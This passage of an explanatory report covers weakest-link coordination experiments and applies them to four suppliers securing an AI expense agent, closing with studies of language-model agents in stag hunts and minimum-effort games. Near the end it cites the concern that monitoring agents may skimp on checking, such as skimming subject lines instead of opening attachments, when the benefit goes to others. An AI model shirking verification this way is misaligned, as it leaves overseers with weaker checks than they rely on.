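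To see why the number of players matters, suppose n players each raise their effort by one unit, one at a time. Each of the first n − 1 players to move loses c. The last one raises the minimum and gains b − c. These gains and losses add up to b − nc, which is the change in the potential. If the players lower their effort by one unit instead, the first to move loses b − c and each of the others then gains c, for a total of nc − b. If players mostly move towards higher payoffs but sometimes make mistakes, the group will tend to drift in whichever direction has the positive total.

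The same condition follows if each player can choose only high or low effort and considers every possible number of high-effort players among the others, from none to all n − 1, equally likely. The chance that all the others choose high effort is then 1/n, so high effort is worthwhile only if c/b is below 1/n.

### Testing the potential function

Goeree and Holt tested the idea with pairs of students who chose efforts between 110 and 170 cents and changed partners in each of ten rounds. A unit of effort cost 0.25 in some sessions and 0.75 in others. Any common effort is an equilibrium at either cost, and the best equilibrium is always 170, so neither the set of equilibria nor payoff dominance predicts that effort will differ between the two costs.

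Choices began near the middle of the range at both costs and then separated. In the last three rounds, effort averaged 159 at the low cost and 126 at the high cost. The potential function predicts this direction, but the averages stopped short of the extremes of 170 and 110. Goeree and Holt account for this by adding random error to the theory. When they estimated the amount of error from these data, the theory gave averages of 154 and 126.

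They then used the same amount of error to predict how groups of three would behave, with one session at each of two costs. At a cost of 0.5, which would be a tie for two players, effort fell to near the predicted average of 129. At a cost of 0.1, the predicted average was 154, but the players exceeded it and stayed at the maximum after the seventh round. The theory predicted the direction correctly in both cases, although it doesn't capture how a group can settle on one outcome and stay there.

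The next table compares the principles with the results of Van Huyck and colleagues.

| | 14 to 16 players | Pairs | Free effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Security | 1 | 1 | No prediction |
| Potential function | 1 | Tie | 7 |
| Result | 1 | 7 in most fixed pairs, mixed in changing pairs | 7 |

In the large groups, nc was about seven times b, far beyond the point at which the potential function switches to low effort. Only the potential function has no wrong entry, but it also can't explain why fixed pairs did so well, because it treats each round as a separate game and leaves out the possibility of teaching a partner.

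### Four suppliers

For the four companies behind the expense agent, high effort passes the test only if each company's cost is less than a quarter of what it gains when all four make the effort. In the earlier weakest-link example, the cost is $3,000 and the gain is $8,000, a ratio of 0.375. The potential function therefore selects no effort, even though full effort would leave every company $5,000 a month better off.

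A company in this position needs to be at least 37.5 percent sure that all three of the others will make the effort, or about 72 percent sure of each if they decide independently. Four companies that trust one another could be that confident. But if one stops making the effort, each of the other three saves $3,000 by stopping too. To return to high effort, three companies would have to pay $3,000 each before the fourth could gain $5,000 by joining them.

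The function would select full effort if the cost fell below $2,000. It would also do so if only two companies were involved, because 0.375 is less than one half. Splitting a job between more suppliers can therefore make low effort more likely, even if everyone's costs and benefits stay the same.

Companies with unequal stakes have a similar function if we first divide each company's payoff by the value it puts on a working system. In the more detailed version of the example, the function peaks where the extra reliability from another unit of effort equals the sum of the companies' cost-to-value ratios.

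The smooth version of the weakest-link rule led to the same condition, and so the same effort of 0.08, at which the system nearly always fails. Adding either a little substitution between efforts or a little error in choosing them to the ideal model therefore leads to the same low effort. However, Goeree and Holt tested only identical players, so applying the idea to unequal companies goes beyond their evidence.

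### Is the weakest-link rule worse than the others?

People who settle on low effort in large weakest-link groups would not necessarily do better under summation, which tempts them to free ride. In 1989, Glenn Harrison and Jack Hirshleifer compared the rules directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. Their players were in pairs, and free riding was least common under the weakest-link rule, as Hirshleifer's theory had predicted.

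*One bad apple spoils the barrel* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) compared summation with the weakest link in groups of ten. Each student received 20 tokens. The first ten a student contributed cost €0.10 each and the next ten €0.50 each. Every token contributed returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15.

The group had to contribute 150 tokens in total under summation, while each member had to contribute at least 15 under the weakest-link rule. In other versions, the students knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 tokens for the group, or between 10 and 20 for each member, with every value equally likely.

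The students played once without communicating. They then joined new groups, and before playing again, each student pledged a contribution and proposed a total for the group. Everyone in the group could see the pledges, which were not binding. The table gives the average probability of reaching the threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Known | 30% | 90% |
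| Weakest link | Unknown | 2% | 15% |
| Summation | Known | 30% | 60% |
| Summation | Unknown | 37% | 50% |

With pledges and a known threshold, the weakest-link groups succeeded more often than the summation groups, at 90 percent versus 60 percent. When the threshold was unknown, the weakest-link groups did much worse, while the summation groups did about as well as before. Even a narrow range of 14 to 16 tokens reduced the weakest-link groups' success to 46 percent. The corresponding range under summation, 140 to 160, gave 74 percent, which Carlsson and colleagues could not distinguish statistically from the 60 percent for a known threshold.

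The equilibria suggest nearly the opposite. When the threshold is unknown, one more token under the weakest-link rule raises the chance of success by 1 in 11 if everyone else contributes enough. That is worth about €1.36, while a token from the expensive half of the endowment costs €0.45 after its €0.05 return. Every common contribution from 10 to 20 tokens is therefore an equilibrium. Under summation, one more token raises the chance of success by only 1 in 101, which is worth about €0.15. The only equilibrium in which everyone contributes the same amount is for everyone to contribute nothing.

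Under the weakest-link rule, the students had good reason to contribute if the others did, but each had to rely on nine other people to settle on the same one of eleven possible levels. A known threshold of 15 gave them an obvious number to aim for. Under summation, the students contributed even though it was not in their private interest, as people often do in public-goods experiments.

### A few low contributors

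Under either rule, students contributed nearly the same amount on average whether or not they knew the threshold. A small minority accounted for the difference. Under the weakest-link rule with pledges, 99 percent of students contributed at least 15 tokens when they knew the threshold. If each of ten people independently has a 99 percent chance of doing so, the whole group succeeds 90 percent of the time, which is the rate Carlsson and colleagues observed.

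When the threshold was unknown, 5 percent of the students contributed nothing and 17 percent contributed fewer than 15 tokens. At those rates, a random group of ten has about a 40 percent chance of including someone who contributes nothing, and only a 16 percent chance that everyone contributes at least 15. In fact, 40 percent of the groups were certain to fail because someone had contributed less than the lowest possible threshold.

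The summation groups had more low contributors than the weakest-link groups but failed much less often. With an unknown threshold, 32 percent of students in the summation groups contributed fewer than 15 tokens, but 25 percent contributed all 20, which helped to make up for the shortfall.

These results fit with Harrison and Hirshleifer's because the weakest-link rule can discourage free riding and still produce less safety. It discourages free riding in groups of ten as well as in pairs, but it also magnifies the harm from whatever low effort remains. Each member of a group of ten has nine others who might contribute too little, compared with one in a pair. Makino and colleagues found the same pattern even in pairs when they compared series and parallel systems.

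The unknown threshold is probably more realistic for the expense agent, because no supplier knows exactly how much protection will stop the next attacker. If the suppliers' efforts add up, those that do more can cover part of a shortfall. They can't do so on a route where every supplier's protection must hold, and high average effort across the four companies would be weak evidence that the firm's mailbox is safe.

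### What the pledges did

Pledges improved the average chance of success in every version, and tripled it for weakest-link groups with a known threshold. Pledges could help under the weakest-link rule because a student who expects the others to keep their pledges has no reason to break their own. In the weakest-link version with a known threshold, all the students who had contributed fewer than 15 tokens in the first round pledged more than they had contributed. In that version, 77 percent of group members then contributed exactly what they had pledged, compared with 52 percent under summation with a known threshold.

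Groups found it harder to agree on a number when they did not know the threshold. The most common pledge was 20, but only 35 percent of students made it. If everyone had pledged 20 and kept to it, that would have removed all risk. Pledges raised the average chance of success from 2 to 15 percent, but most groups still failed.

The round with pledges always came second, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Carlsson and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the students did not learn the results of the first round before playing the second.

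The success of the known-threshold groups also shows the limits of the potential function. Contributing 15 tokens cost a student €2.75 after their own return and could save €15, a ratio of 0.18. With ten players, the function selects no contribution when this ratio is above one tenth. Nine out of ten groups succeeded anyway, once they knew the threshold and had heard one another's intentions. The function describes where people tend to end up when they adjust their choices separately, whereas these students communicated first and played only once.

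The finding that uncertainty does no harm under summation is less certain. Each version had only ten groups, or eight in one case, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg with a very similar summation game, an unknown threshold reduced success from 80 to 7 percent. Their participants pledged about as much but contributed only about half of it. They had also played five practice rounds, and Carlsson and colleagues suggest, but can't confirm, that this may have taught them not to believe one another.

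If it is right, the value of a pledge depends entirely on the parties' experience with earlier pledges. Four suppliers that have watched one another miss deadlines and ignore bug reports might get little from a joint pledge.

### How common is coordination failure?

After the early experiments, many economists concluded that groups generally fail to coordinate, and in 2003 Colin Camerer listed this as one of the field's basic findings. But Devetag and Ortmann reviewed the experiments that followed and concluded that coordination failure is "likely to be the exception rather than the rule", in the laboratory and outside it.

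They argue that Van Huyck and colleagues had combined several conditions that make coordination difficult. The groups were large, one low choice was enough to spoil the result, effort was fairly expensive compared with the benefit, and the players couldn't communicate. When later experimenters relaxed one or more of these conditions, for example by letting players communicate, groups often did better.

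Some of the strongest evidence comes from an experiment by Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio. Groups of eight people played 75 rounds in changing pairs, choosing between a safe payoff and a risky option that paid 1 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. The safe payoff changed from round to round, so players never faced exactly the same game twice and had to look for a general principle. In the last ten rounds, players still chose the risky option about 90 percent of the time when the safe one paid more than one half, although security and risk dominance both predict the safe choice in that case.

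Devetag and Ortmann add that the remedies make experiments more realistic. Colleagues and business partners usually talk, work together repeatedly and see some of what the others do, but players in the original experiment could not talk and learned only the group's lowest effort. Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *The Surprising Capacity of the Company You Keep*, find that more cohesive groups are more likely to reach the better outcomes in weakest-link games.

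The review is convincing that failure depends on circumstances, but less convincing on how often it occurs outside the laboratory. A list of ways to help groups succeed doesn't show how many real groups use them, and Devetag and Ortmann accept that a survey of experiments can hardly settle the question, since few experimenters base their costs and payoffs on data from real organisations. Rankin and colleagues' players were also in pairs, the group size at which coordination is easiest. In Weber's table, no group of eight or more had a minimum above 1 by the fifth round.

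Weber starts from the same puzzle, that large organisations do coordinate although large laboratory groups don't. Part of the answer may be that we mostly see the successes. A company whose departments never managed to work together is unlikely to be around to study, and the same is true of a product whose suppliers each waited for the others.

The expense agent's suppliers resemble the successful groups in some respects and the failed ones in others. There are only four of them, they work together for months or years, and nothing stops them from talking. But they can see little of one another's effort, and they don't know how much would be enough. They may also leave these decisions to AI agents, whereas all the players in these experiments were people. Four companies whose security engineers speak every week have much in common with the pairs that stayed together. If the host has never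 heard of the monitoring operator, and their only connection is the firm that hired them both, the suppliers are closer to Van Huyck's silent groups.

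## What raises effort in weakest-link experiments?

In the simplest weakest-link version of the expense agent, a company had to be about 72 percent sure that each of the other three would make an effort before its own effort was worthwhile. Experimenters have found several ways to get groups past thresholds like this. Some change the payoffs so that players need less confidence in one another, others raise that confidence, and a few let players exclude whoever contributes least.

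### Talking before play

Talk can change only players' beliefs about what others will do. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992), pairs chose between a safe option that paid 800 points and a risky one that paid 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. The risky option was therefore the better bet only for a player at least 80 percent confident that the partner would choose it too. Failure to coordinate on the risky option was widespread when players couldn't communicate, and still common when only one of them could announce a plan. It disappeared when both could, even though the announcements weren't binding and partners kept changing. According to Agranov's later survey of such experiments, *Communication in Games*, one speaker is usually enough in games like this, and results with two speakers vary more between studies.

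Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, tested messages between players in groups of nine, using the game of Van Huyck and colleagues in which players choose an effort from 1 to 7. Before each of eight rounds, every player sent a number for the effort they intended to choose, and a screen showed how many players had sent each number. The four groups without messages slid towards low effort, as usual. The eight groups with messages coordinated better from the start and moved quickly towards 7. Choices often matched messages, though a group's messages were not always unanimous. Because players sent new messages before every round, we can't tell whether the improvement would have lasted once the messages stopped. Weber notes that large groups in other experiments found coordination difficult even when they could communicate.

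Players may have reason to doubt a free message. A player who announces 7 and expects to be believed has good reason to choose 7, but the economist Robert Aumann pointed out that a player who plans to do something else might send the same message. This matters most if a careless sender profits from the others' care. Devetag and Ortmann describe an experiment in which Clark, Kay and Sefton changed the safe option so that it paid 900 if the partner took the risk and 700 if not. Every player then wanted their partner to take the risk, whatever they planned to do themselves, and messages became less effective.

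The expense agent's suppliers are in a similar position on any route that crosses several layers. A host benefits from a well-trained model even if the host itself is careless, so it would encourage the model developer either way. For the suppliers, the equivalent of these messages is a meeting before each release where the four security teams say what they will do. A specific plan, such as fixing serious flaws within a week, is more useful than a general commitment because the others can check whether the company kept to it.

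### Promises that are harder to break

In *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015) asked players to sign a voluntary truth-telling oath before exchanging messages. Coordination rose by nearly 50 percent, senders were more truthful, and receivers trusted them more. The oath did not change the payoffs, so it worked through beliefs and perhaps through the players' reluctance to break their word. A signed statement by a named security officer might have a similar effect, although a company can replace the officer.

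Binding commitments raise effort more than non-binding talk because players can't back out. *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment* (Avoyan and Ramos, 2023) tests a minimum-effort game in which players communicate while gradually committing themselves to what they say. In theory, this makes full effort the only outcome. In the experiment, players earned significantly more than without the procedure, and groups were more efficient than with several kinds of non-binding talk.

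The earlier four-supplier example shows why commitment works so well. Once three companies have committed, the fourth gains $5,000 a month by joining them. The third can foresee this, so it can safely commit too, and the same reasoning applies to the second company and then the first. The companies could also sign an agreement that takes effect only when all four have signed, so that none risks paying $3,000 for nothing. Either arrangement requires a way to check that each company keeps its promise.

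In the two-player experiments in *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (2016), players sent far fewer messages when each one cost a little, though they could still coordinate about as often as when messages were free. Similarly, suppliers may stop attending joint security reviews that take up a lot of staff time, but poor attendance alone doesn't prove that they have stopped making an effort.

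### Growing a group from a pair

Pairs usually reach high effort and large groups don't, so Weber tried to build large groups out of successful pairs. Two students played the minimum game for several rounds. Others then joined, almost always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew in advance, until there were twelve. In nine sessions, the newcomers had seen the lowest effort chosen in each earlier round. In three sessions, they had waited in another room and didn't know the earlier results. Five more groups started with all twelve players.

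| | Average lowest effort with 4 to 6 players | Lowest effort on first reaching 12 players |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers knew the history | 4.5 to 7.0 | 7, 7, 7, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 |
| Newcomers did not | 1.0 to 3.8 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Group started with 12 | | Never above 4, and later 1 in every group |

Growth works by changing beliefs. The payoffs are the same in all three rows, but a newcomer who has watched a group succeed expects it to keep succeeding, and the existing members know this. Growth is still far from reliable, since a third of the groups whose newcomers knew the history had collapsed by the time they reached twelve members. Of the three groups that arrived at 7, only one stayed there to the end. In the other two, the lowest effort fell in the last rounds, as it often does when players know a game is about to end.

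Most drops in a group's lowest effort (24 of 34) coincided with someone joining. In one session, the players came to expect the lowest effort to fall by one whenever the group grew, and some reduced their own effort in anticipation. Weber also describes an experiment in which a player acting as manager decided how fast to expand. All four managers expanded too quickly at first. Two then started again more slowly and reached twelve players, one with a lowest effort of 6 and the other with 7.

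The firm could build its expense agent in the same way. The model developer and the tool builder would first run a small pilot on the tool builder's machines, with access to one mailbox and no authority to pay claims. The host would join after seeing the pilot's test results and incident records, and the monitoring operator would join after seeing the results from all three. The firm would have to repeat this whenever it replaced a supplier, because a new host that doesn't know the others' record is like a newcomer from the other room. This approach would help a firm less if it already has four suppliers making little effort, and Weber offers no remedy for a large group stuck in that position.

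### Paying for a place

Before each round of a nine-player game, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) auctioned the right to play, and the players then coordinated on the best equilibrium. Suppose places in the minimum game sell for $1.15. Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7, $1.20 if everyone chooses 6, and $1.10 if everyone chooses 5, so nobody who expected everyone to choose 5 would pay the price. All the players can see the price, so each can infer that the others expect an effort of at least 6. The price changes players' beliefs but not their incentives, because they can't recover the money by choosing a lower number.

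The auction experiment used the group's median effort, not the minimum. But Devetag and Ortmann report that Cachon and Camerer charged players a fixed fee in both median and minimum games, and that players reached the best equilibrium in both. They attribute this to loss avoidance, meaning that people avoid choices certain to lose them money.

Suppliers could pay for a place by funding an expensive outside test of their own layer before they join. But this payment signals confidence in the system's safety only if the supplier could not recover the money without a safe system. A host that obtains a general security certificate can use it to attract thousands of other customers, so the certificate is little evidence of how safe the host expects this agent to be.

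### Raising the reward

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, studied groups of four, the same number as the expense agent's suppliers. The players were "employees" of an imaginary firm, and each chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. An employee's earnings were

200 + B × (lowest effort) − 5 × (own effort)

where B is the bonus. For the first ten rounds, B was 6. By the tenth round, 45 of the 58 groups had a lowest effort of zero. The experimenters then raised the bonus for most groups and left it at 6 for the rest. The table shows what happened to the groups that were stuck at zero when their bonus rose.

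| Bonus in rounds 11 to 20 | Confidence needed in each of the other three | Stuck groups in which everyone chose 40 by round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 10 | 85% or 79% | 8 of 14 |
| 14 | 71% | 7 of 24 |

In groups whose bonus stayed at 6, which requires 94 percent confidence, the average minimum did not rise. Pausing the game and announcing the same bonus again was therefore not enough to raise it.

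The largest bonus increase helped no more than the smaller ones, and perhaps less, although it should have helped most if the bonus worked only by changing payoffs. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the increase worked mainly as a signal to everyone at once that it was time to try again. In every stuck group, at least one player responded by raising effort by 20 or more. The more players did so, the higher the group's effort tended to be ten rounds later. The potential function from the previous section doesn't account for this effect. It selects zero effort in groups of four unless B is above 20, so it predicts that none of these bonuses would work.

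Some of the gains survived when the bonus was reduced. The bonus went from 14 back to 6 in ten groups, eight of which had a minimum effort above zero just before the cut. Minimum effort held in four of those eight and fell in the other four. When one member lowered their effort after the cut, the group recovered if the others held steady but not if they followed. In the groups whose bonus fell only to 10, average minimum effort rose. Groups that waited twenty rounds for a higher bonus responded slightly less well to it than groups that waited ten.

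A temporary bonus can therefore be a bargain. The imaginary firm keeps 60 − 4B for each unit of the lowest effort, which is 28 at a bonus of 8 but only 4 at a bonus of 14. Brandts and Cooper cite a case study by Knez and Simester of a similar scheme at Continental Airlines, which in the 1990s began rewarding employees for punctual arrivals across the whole airline. Knez and Simester argue that the scheme succeeded partly because staff in each unit knew that those in the others had the same reason to work harder. Continental's recovery could have had many causes, but this explanation matches the laboratory results.

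The expense agent's client could pay all four suppliers a bonus based on the worst layer's score in a regular test. Going by the experiment, a modest bonus announced to all four together would work better than a large one negotiated privately with each. The bonus would have to depend on a test of every layer, because a bonus for months without a reported accident might also reward suppliers for not looking for problems.

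### Competition between groups

Making groups compete also changes payoffs. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, report that groups in an experiment by Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (2002) were more likely to reach better equilibria when they had to outperform each other. Weber lists this experiment among the few in which different incentives improved coordination in groups of seven or eight. In a contest, players lose more when their group's minimum is low. They may also be more confident in their teammates, who stand to lose as well.

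Two complete teams of suppliers could compete for the firm's contract, with the firm choosing the team whose weakest layer did best in tests. This would do little to raise the effort of a supplier that belongs to both teams. If both teams use the same developer's model, the developer earns its fee whichever team wins. That could happen often, because there are few leading model developers.

### Choosing partners

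All the remedies so far keep the group fixed. Riedl and colleagues instead let players avoid those who made too little effort. In each of 30 rounds, every player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and proposed which of the others to interact with. Two players interacted only if both agreed. A player's earnings depended on the lowest effort among their partners and were proportional to the share of the group they interacted with. In the comparison groups, everyone had to interact with everyone else.

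| Group size | Choice of partners | Number of groups | Average lowest effort | Earnings as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 8 | 2.9 | 61% |
| 8 | Yes | 10 | 6.3 | 88% |
| 24 | No | 3 | 1.0 | 48% |
| 24 | Yes | 3 | 5.4 | 78% |

When players could choose their partners, nine of the ten smaller groups reached a minimum effort of 7 within ten rounds, and effort stayed high until a few players reduced theirs near the end. The larger groups did almost as well, although no fixed group of that size ever rose above a minimum effort of 1.

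In the groups of eight, players who made at least as much effort as a partner were excluded by that partner only 0.6 percent of the time. The rate was 38.5 percent for players who made less effort than the partner and the least of anyone the partner dealt with. Most players excluded by someone who had made more effort then raised their own, and the others took them back. By the ninth round, at least 94 percent of possible pairs were interacting. Exclusion therefore removes low contributors only briefly, and after that the threat of it is enough to keep effort up. In about half of the cases, players who excluded a partner earned less in that round than if they had kept the partner.

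The published version, *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), adds that partner choice helps even when exclusion costs the excluded player no money, so the threat of losing money is not the only reason it works. Careful players can also protect themselves by dealing only with one another.

AI suppliers could similarly exclude a careless company by refusing to connect to it. A tool builder might drop support for a host that ignores reported flaws, then restore it once the host fixes them. But a player in a group of 24 who drops one partner loses only 1/23 of their earnings, while an expense agent can't run at all without a host. The threat of exclusion is credible only if another host is ready to take over. It would be least credible against a model developer if the other three suppliers have built their products around its model.

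The developer's central position could also help raise effort. *Highly flexible neighborhood promotes efficient coordination* (2020) studies a game based on average effort, including in star-shaped networks, where one player is connected to all the others. It finds that when players in these networks can choose their partners freely, they form other connections and the central player becomes less able to lead the group to high effort, which cancels some of the benefit of free choice. A large developer that sets a good example might likewise have less influence once its partners can easily go elsewhere.

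### Seeing what each member does

Players in the original minimum game learned only the group's lowest effort, so they couldn't tell whether one member had been careless or fifteen had. Brandts and Cooper showed players all four efforts in their group, without names. When they showed only the lowest effort in a related experiment, about as many groups got stuck, but substantially fewer recovered when the bonus rose. This makes sense, because if one player tries 40 while another stays at zero, the minimum doesn't change, and the others can join the attempt only if they see the individual efforts.

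Visibility works by changing members' beliefs, and its effect is weak without other support. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that on balance it helps, especially in small groups, but they note exceptions. For example, in the experiment on partner choice, members of the comparison groups could also look up everything each member had done, but they could do nothing about those who were holding the group back, and the groups of 24 never got above 1.

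Visibility also makes talk more reliable. In two-player experiments by Duffy and Feltovich, also reviewed by Devetag and Ortmann, coordination was high when players could announce their plans, and it improved further when others could catch them lying. The suppliers could share test results, how long each takes to repair flaws, and records of blocked actions. Sharing with only one partner is less useful, because a tool builder that sees the host working hard still doesn't know whether the host has good reason to trust the other two or is only hoping to encourage them.

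### Are the suppliers like laboratory players?

Suppliers have some advantages over laboratory players. They can talk, work together for years and sign contracts. They are also organisations, and Riedl and colleagues cite an experiment by Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter in which five players coordinated better when each was a small group rather than an individual. Suppliers don't have to act simultaneously either, but acting later reduces a company's guesswork only if it can see what an earlier one has done.

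Raising effort is probably harder for the suppliers than for laboratory players because trying it costs them more. A laboratory player who raises effort to test whether the others will follow loses a few cents. Berninghaus and Ehrhart found that groups did better when they played more rounds for smaller amounts, which made such tests even cheaper. Rebuilding a sandbox is a much larger risk. The suppliers could reduce it by improving their layers in stages, each continuing only if the others keep up.

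Slow feedback is a more serious difference. Laboratory players learn the lowest effort after every round, whereas suppliers may learn of a weakness only after an attacker has used it. Suppose that intruders attack the host once a year. A careful host stops them 90 percent of the time and a careless one 50 percent of the time, and the other companies initially consider both types equally likely. After a year without a breach, they should be 64 percent sure that the host is careful. They need a second year without a breach to pass the 72 percent required in the earlier example. Remedies that depend on a good record, such as growing the group slowly, would take years if the only evidence were the absence of breaches. Tests and inspections would provide evidence much sooner.

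One advantage of slow feedback is that it can interrupt the downward spiral seen in large laboratory groups. Companies that never hear of a partner's lapse can't respond to it, so a brief lapse may end before it spreads, although the firm's mailbox is still exposed during the lapse.

### When the players are unequal

Almost all of these experiments used identical players, whereas the suppliers differ from one another. The few experiments with unequal players are less encouraging. Agranov compared two versions of a game with a safe option and a risky one. Talk was highly effective when both players gained equally from the better outcome, but had little effect when only one gained. Brandts, Cooper and Fatas (2007) studied leadership in groups with unequal costs. Riedl and colleagues list this study among those in which better incentives raised effort in groups of four without making the groups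 fully efficient.

In the more detailed version of the expense agent, the host won't keep its effort above 0.69, however much it trusts the others. If the four companies are stuck at 0.2, talk, a shared history or a temporary bonus could still raise them to 0.69, and they could stay there without further help, but none of these would keep them above that level. In the bonus experiment, gains could last after the bonus was cut back to its old level because every common level of effort was still an equilibrium there.

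A lasting payment to the host can raise effort further. Suppose the model developer promises the host an extra $10,000 for every month in which the system works. This doubles the host's stake and makes it willing to exert an effort of 1.39, the same as the tool builder. In the best equilibrium, reliability then rises from 50 to 75 percent. The developer pays an average of $7,500 a month, but its expected payoff net of the payment rises from $46,500 to about $60,600.

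## Do AI agents coordinate better than people?

AI agents now do some of the checking inside the layers, and they often choose how much to do. For instance, the monitoring operator might have an agent read the expense agent's records. That agent can open every attachment, which takes computing time, or only skim the subject lines. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, points out that an agent spends its own effort when it verifies a claim or inspects a plan, while the benefit often goes to another agent. If several suppliers leave such choices to agents, the players in the weakest-link game are language models, and results from human players may not apply to them.

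### Ten models and a minimum

The largest test is by Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They had 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, play six economic games. In the weakest-link game, ten players each chose an effort from 0 to 10 in each of five rounds and earned

2 × (lowest effort) − (own effort)

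Each player earns 10 if everyone chooses 10, and nothing if everyone chooses 0. A player who chooses 10 while someone else chooses 0 loses 10. Choosing 10 over 0 is worthwhile only for a player who is about 93 percent sure that each of the other nine will choose 10. Groups of people this large nearly always end up near the bottom of the range, but the models came within 20 percent of the best outcome in 64 percent of cases.

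The models did far worse in two games that, unlike the weakest-link game, tempt players to free ride. In a public goods game, players could keep tokens or put them into a pool that benefited their group, and play was near the best outcome in only 2.4 percent of cases. In the other game, ten players could each take up to 10 tokens from a common stock of 100, and whatever remained was tripled and split equally among them. Play was near the best outcome in 0.5 percent of cases.

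The 64 percent probably overstates how well the models coordinated. Kumar and colleagues measured average effort, but the payoff depends on the lowest effort. If nine players choose 10 and one chooses 0, the average is 9, which looks nearly ideal, but the nine players have lost 10 each. Some small models also seem to choose extreme numbers in any game. They chose efforts of 9.9 to 10 in this game, took nearly all they could from the common stock in another, and contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens a round in a third, where 1.25 would have been enough.

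The instructions also helped by stating that everyone would do best if all players chose 10. A second version omitted that sentence but still described the challenge as coordinating on high effort. Averaged over the games, the change in wording made no clear difference.

On average across the six games, larger models played closer to the best outcome. On a scale from 0 (the best outcome) to 1 (the selfish or cautious equilibrium), a tenfold increase in size moved play 0.058 closer to the best. Prompts to consider the other players' reasoning moved it 0.035 closer, while prompts to reason step by step had no effect. But these averages don't show that larger models are better at the weakest-link game. Three of the larger models that Kumar and colleagues single out made efforts of only 6.1 to 9.5 there, lower than those of the small models that always went to extremes.

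### Why did other agents fail?

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested four agents on a much easier game, a stag hunt, which is a weakest-link game with only two choices. If all four hunted the stag, each earned 10 points. If anyone hunted a hare instead, the stag hunters earned nothing and each hare hunter earned 3. When the four agents ran on four different models, they cooperated 0 percent of the time.

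Neither the payoffs nor the group size can explain why these agents did worse than those of Kumar and colleagues. With four players and these payoffs, an agent needs to be only 67 percent sure that each of the others will cooperate. In a third experiment, from *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten copies of one small model played a stag hunt that paid 20 if all ten hunted the stag, while hunting a hare always paid 12. They coordinated well, even though an agent in that game needs to be 94 percent sure of each of the others.

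| Players | Confidence needed in each other player | Result without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ten players in Kumar and colleagues | 93% | Near the best outcome in 64% of cases |
| Ten copies in Ilami and Heydari | 94% | 81% of the highest possible earnings |
| Four different models in Madmoun and Lahlou | 67% | 0% cooperation |
| Two pairs of related models in Madmoun and Lahlou | 67% | 52% cooperation |

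The results use different measures, so only large differences mean much. In the second row, always hunting hares would have earned 60 percent of the maximum. The groups that did well in the harder games were made up of copies of one model. Kumar and colleagues ran 50 simulations for each model, which implies that all ten players in a group used the same one. The last two rows fit this pattern, as replacing four unrelated models with two same-family pairs raised cooperation from 0 to 52 percent.

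Copies have an advantage because their choices tend to be correlated, which removes the extra risk of a large group. This could also explain why group size had no clear effect in Kumar and colleagues' data, which included weakest-link groups of 6 to 20 players. However, the estimate of that effect combines all the games.

The instructions differed as well. Madmoun and Lahlou told each agent that its only goal was to maximise its own score, and described the hare as the safe, low-risk choice. Ilami and Heydari told their agents that everyone would earn far more by coordinating on the stag. The experiments also used different models, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from mixing models.

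### Two players and a realistic story

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to isolate the effect of mixing. It contains 1,535 two-player scenarios about risks such as election manipulation, medical malpractice and autonomous weapons, each based on one of six games. Fifteen models read each scenario from both sides and recommended an action for each player. The two recommendations produced the best joint outcome in 61 percent of cases.

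That overall figure covers several different problems. In the 317 stag hunts, the average was 57 percent, ranging from 20 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 85 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B. In another 19 percent of stag hunts, both sides chose the safe option, and in the rest they mostly failed to match. Copies can therefore match and still settle on the worse equilibrium. In GPT-5.2's stag hunts, the two sides matched 73 percent of the time, but more often on the safe action than on the risky one.

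When the researchers paired one model's choice with another's, success in the stag hunts fell by about 7 points. The models didn't know who their partners were, so the pairing only recombined the same recommendations. This suggests that copies can do better just by being alike, without recognising one another. But five of the fifteen models did better with other partners than with themselves. The average drop is also far smaller than the gap between Madmoun and Lahlou's groups, although an odd member has more chances to spoil the result in a group of four than in a pair.

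The way a game is presented also affects coordination. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories about the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken made the best joint outcome about 11 points less common. In games where players only had to pick the same one of two equally good options, shuffling the order of the options reduced success by about 10 points. Some of the models had been matching by choosing the first option listed. Agents from two suppliers could rely on this only if they saw the same list in the same order.

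The scenarios also involved one-off decisions, and the models advised people instead of acting for themselves. An agent that runs a monitoring service for months can learn from what its partners do.

### Messages, memory and visibility

Most of the failures in Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt disappeared when each agent sent the group a single word before choosing, with no obligation to keep to it. Cooperation rose from 0 to 96.7 percent among the four different models and from 52 to 100 percent among the two related pairs. In the rounds where agents cooperated, 73 percent of the messages were "stag". Words such as "together" worked less well because they didn't name an action.

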